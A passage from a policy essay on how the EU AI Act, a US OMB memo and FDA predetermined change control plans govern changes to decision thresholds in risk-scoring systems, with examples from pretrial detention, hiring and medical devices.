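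Once the rules apply, most of the duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, rather than on the deployer, such as a court or an employer. Several of these duties affect thresholds. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, the provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the measures used, in the instructions for use. Changing the threshold can make this declaration wrong, depending on the measure. False-alarm and miss rates declared at a threshold of 30% would be wrong for a court that lowered the threshold to 15%, but a measure of how well the system ranks people would remain correct at any threshold.

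Technical standards could specify which measures a provider must declare, but the European standard on accuracy was still under development when Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, wrote its guide to this part of the Act.

The Act also requires automatic logs. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, which reproduces the provision, says the logs must help to identify situations that could lead to a substantial modification, the Act's term for a change big enough to need a new assessment. Deployers must keep their logs for at least six months, according to the summary of the European Commission's *Article 26*. Six months may be long enough to investigate a complaint, but a deployer that wants to detect threshold drift by comparing this year's flags with last year's will have to keep its logs for longer.

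Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. The duty to follow instructions could be the simplest control on thresholds. If the instructions permit only settings between 0.80 and 0.90, a deployer that chooses 0.75 has broken them, regardless of the size of the change. But providers have a commercial reason to permit a wide range, because customers like to choose. Human oversight is less useful for controlling thresholds. It can catch a wrong decision about one person, but it also preserves the overrides that judges and officers have used to move effective thresholds.

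### When a new setting counts as a substantial modification

*Article 3* in the European Commission's edition of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements). The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. *Recital 128* is a little broader, covering changes that "may affect" compliance. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment.

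It is unclear whether this covers a threshold. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank job applicants. The retailer's personnel department uses the vendor's settings screen to adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may change. Schnurr treats this as an open question for guidelines that the Commission was still preparing in June 2026.

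One possible test comes from the EU's older product-safety guidance, under which a change is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment and creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. Almost any change to a threshold raises one risk and lowers another, so regulators applying this test would have to decide whose risk counts. A lower shortlist cut-off gives more applicants an interview, which applicants would presumably welcome, while a lower detention threshold puts more people in jail.

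Schnurr also suggests asking whether a change significantly affects performance or bias. Lowering the British face search threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 would easily meet that criterion if the Act applied in Britain, since it roughly quadrupled the false-match rate for Black women in the laboratory's tests.

A customer's freedom to change the threshold depends largely on what the provider foresaw in the original assessment. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define that assessment. If a vendor assesses its hiring software at every cut-off from 40 to 90, a customer can move freely within that range. This is sensible if the vendor tested the whole range. But the EU's 2026 amendments indicate that, among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, so providers of hiring or detention software would be checking their own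 work.

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer that makes a substantial modification legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. These consequences should make a court or employer hesitate to move a threshold, but they also give it a strong incentive to call the change minor. Schnurr finds no direct duty to tell the original provider about the change.

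An institution could also change a threshold substantially through a series of small adjustments. Five cuts of three percentage points would lower a detention threshold from 30% to 15%, which would double the number of people detained in the first section's example, though each cut might look like routine tuning. Schnurr proposes that the Commission consider periodically reassessing whether small changes have added up to a substantial one, and notes that this would make compliance more burdensome. The burden should be modest for thresholds, because the institution would only need to compare the current setting with the last one it assessed.

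### US federal agencies

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, with rules for "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices. They must test a system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the system afterwards, train its operators, keep humans accountable, and offer people a way to appeal where appropriate. Someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment.

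Changing only a threshold doesn't clearly trigger a new review. Under the memo, monitoring should detect changes to a system after deployment, and each impact assessment should include a plan for reassessment. It would be good for an agency to state in that plan that any new threshold requires a fresh assessment. But the memo doesn't specifically mention thresholds, so an agency could treat a new one as an ordinary setting.

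The memo covers only some of the tools in this field. It doesn't apply to state courts or to federal probation officers, who work for the judiciary. It does apply to ICE and the Bureau of Prisons, which are executive agencies, but its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The Bureau's tool probably meets the definition because its points came from a statistical model. ICE's detention tool might not, since officials seem to have chosen its points themselves. It would make little sense to exempt a tool from review because it was built without data.

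An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice in writing, for example if following it would seriously impede critical operations, and must publish a summary. This is better than an undisclosed exception, but the officer works for the agency, which may itself want more flags. The memo is an instruction within the executive branch, so a detained person generally couldn't sue to enforce it. A later administration can also withdraw it, just as this memo replaced one from March 2024.

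### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration normally requires a manufacturer to get a new clearance or approval for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For a device that flags possible disease, the threshold determines how many sick patients it misses and how many healthy ones it flags. A large enough change to the threshold would therefore probably need a new submission, even if the model stayed the same.

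Congress created an alternative in December 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test and introduce each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking authorisation again. Changes outside the plan follow the normal rules.

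The manufacturer of a hypothetical detector for atrial fibrillation, the irregular heartbeat from the first section, could ask permission to set the threshold anywhere from 20% to 40%. The plan might require it to test each new setting on 2,000 patients whose data it had never used, and to keep the old setting if, at the new one, the device caught fewer than 95% of cases or wrongly flagged more than 10% of healthy people. The manufacturer could then quickly lower the threshold from 38% to 22% if the new setting passed the test, but the plan would not cover a move to 15%, even with good test results.

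The FDA's approach combines several of the safeguards, because the regulator is separate from the manufacturer, sees the reasons in advance, and can require a test after each change. The EU Act similarly makes an exception for changes the provider planned and assessed beforehand. The main difference is that the FDA has to agree to the plan, whereas the provider assesses itself for most of the EU's listed high-risk uses.

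The FDA's control also has gaps. The agency regulates manufacturers, not how doctors practise, so a hospital that tells nurses to act on a sepsis score of 5 instead of 6 has usually changed its effective threshold without changing the device. A plan for changing one device also may not anticipate the effects on another. Schnurr describes a hypothetical European hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's vendor recalibrates its model under an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. This changes some patients' ratings and therefore the alarm thresholds on the ward, although nobody has changed the ward system or checked whether it still works.

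Advance approval is a promising model for courts and police, but there is little evidence so far on whether it leads to better thresholds. To find out, researchers would need to compare the number of errors from devices that changed under a plan with the number from similar devices that went through a full review.

### When the existing threshold is wrong

All of these rules make it somewhat harder to change the current threshold, which may be a bad one. Counties that adopt the PSA write their first matrix before they have local data. The first cut points for federal prisoners came from halving an average reoffending rate, which has no obvious connection to the harm of a crime or of a month in prison. It would be odd to let officials choose a threshold quickly but require a long procedure from anyone else who wants to correct it.

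Delaying a change to the threshold also harms people. Suppose the court with 1,000 defendants a year detains people at a 15% risk and finds that its own cost ratio justifies a threshold of 30%. If the review takes six months, the court will detain about 150 more people during that time than it would have at the higher threshold, and roughly 128 of them would not have been arrested if released. If a court needed to become stricter, the same delay would lead to more crimes.

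Rules that restrict threshold changes also face a democratic objection. How many needless detentions to accept to prevent a burglary is a moral question, and a panel of statisticians has no special authority to answer it, while voters can remove legislators who get it wrong. On this view, New Jersey's legislature was entitled to demand stricter treatment of gun charges and Kentucky's to demand more releases, and a rule that stopped either of them would let experts overrule elected legislators.

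Both objections are good arguments against freezing the threshold, but they don't justify a loose procedure for changing it. A county can change the threshold every year and still keep the same owner, the same duty to give reasons and the same test after each change. The FDA's plans work this way. A county could likewise agree in advance to raise its threshold by one point if, two years in a row, fewer than 15% of the people released just below it were arrested. It would then not need to reopen the whole argument each time.

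Fixing the score doesn't fix the risk threshold, because the risk behind a given score can change, as in the earlier example of text-message reminders. A legislature that cares about the level of risk should therefore avoid writing a score into law. It could legislate the cost ratio instead and leave the courts to work out from recent data which score matches it. Elected legislators would then make the moral judgement and leave the prediction to the courts, which have the records. The reason for a change in the threshold would also be clear to everyone. For example, if legislators decided that a miss was as bad as six false alarms rather than four, the threshold would fall from 20% to about 14%.

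No court procedure can prevent a legislature from passing a bypass rule for whatever crime is in the news. One can probably do no more than ask legislators to publish an estimate of the extra false alarms before they vote. New Jersey's courts produced such an estimate for gun charges in March 2022, and the law that followed in June did not go as far as presuming detention. There is no direct evidence that the estimate changed any votes.

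It is also debatable whether stricter and more lenient changes should face the same procedure. A court's mistakes are harder to discover after it tightens a threshold than after it loosens one, which is a reason to require more evidence before it tightens. An AI developer that finds its model giving out weapons instructions should instead tighten first and gather evidence afterward. It should lower the threshold for blocking requests that day and set the change to expire after, say, 60 days, so that it has to count the harmless requests being blocked before making the new setting permanent.
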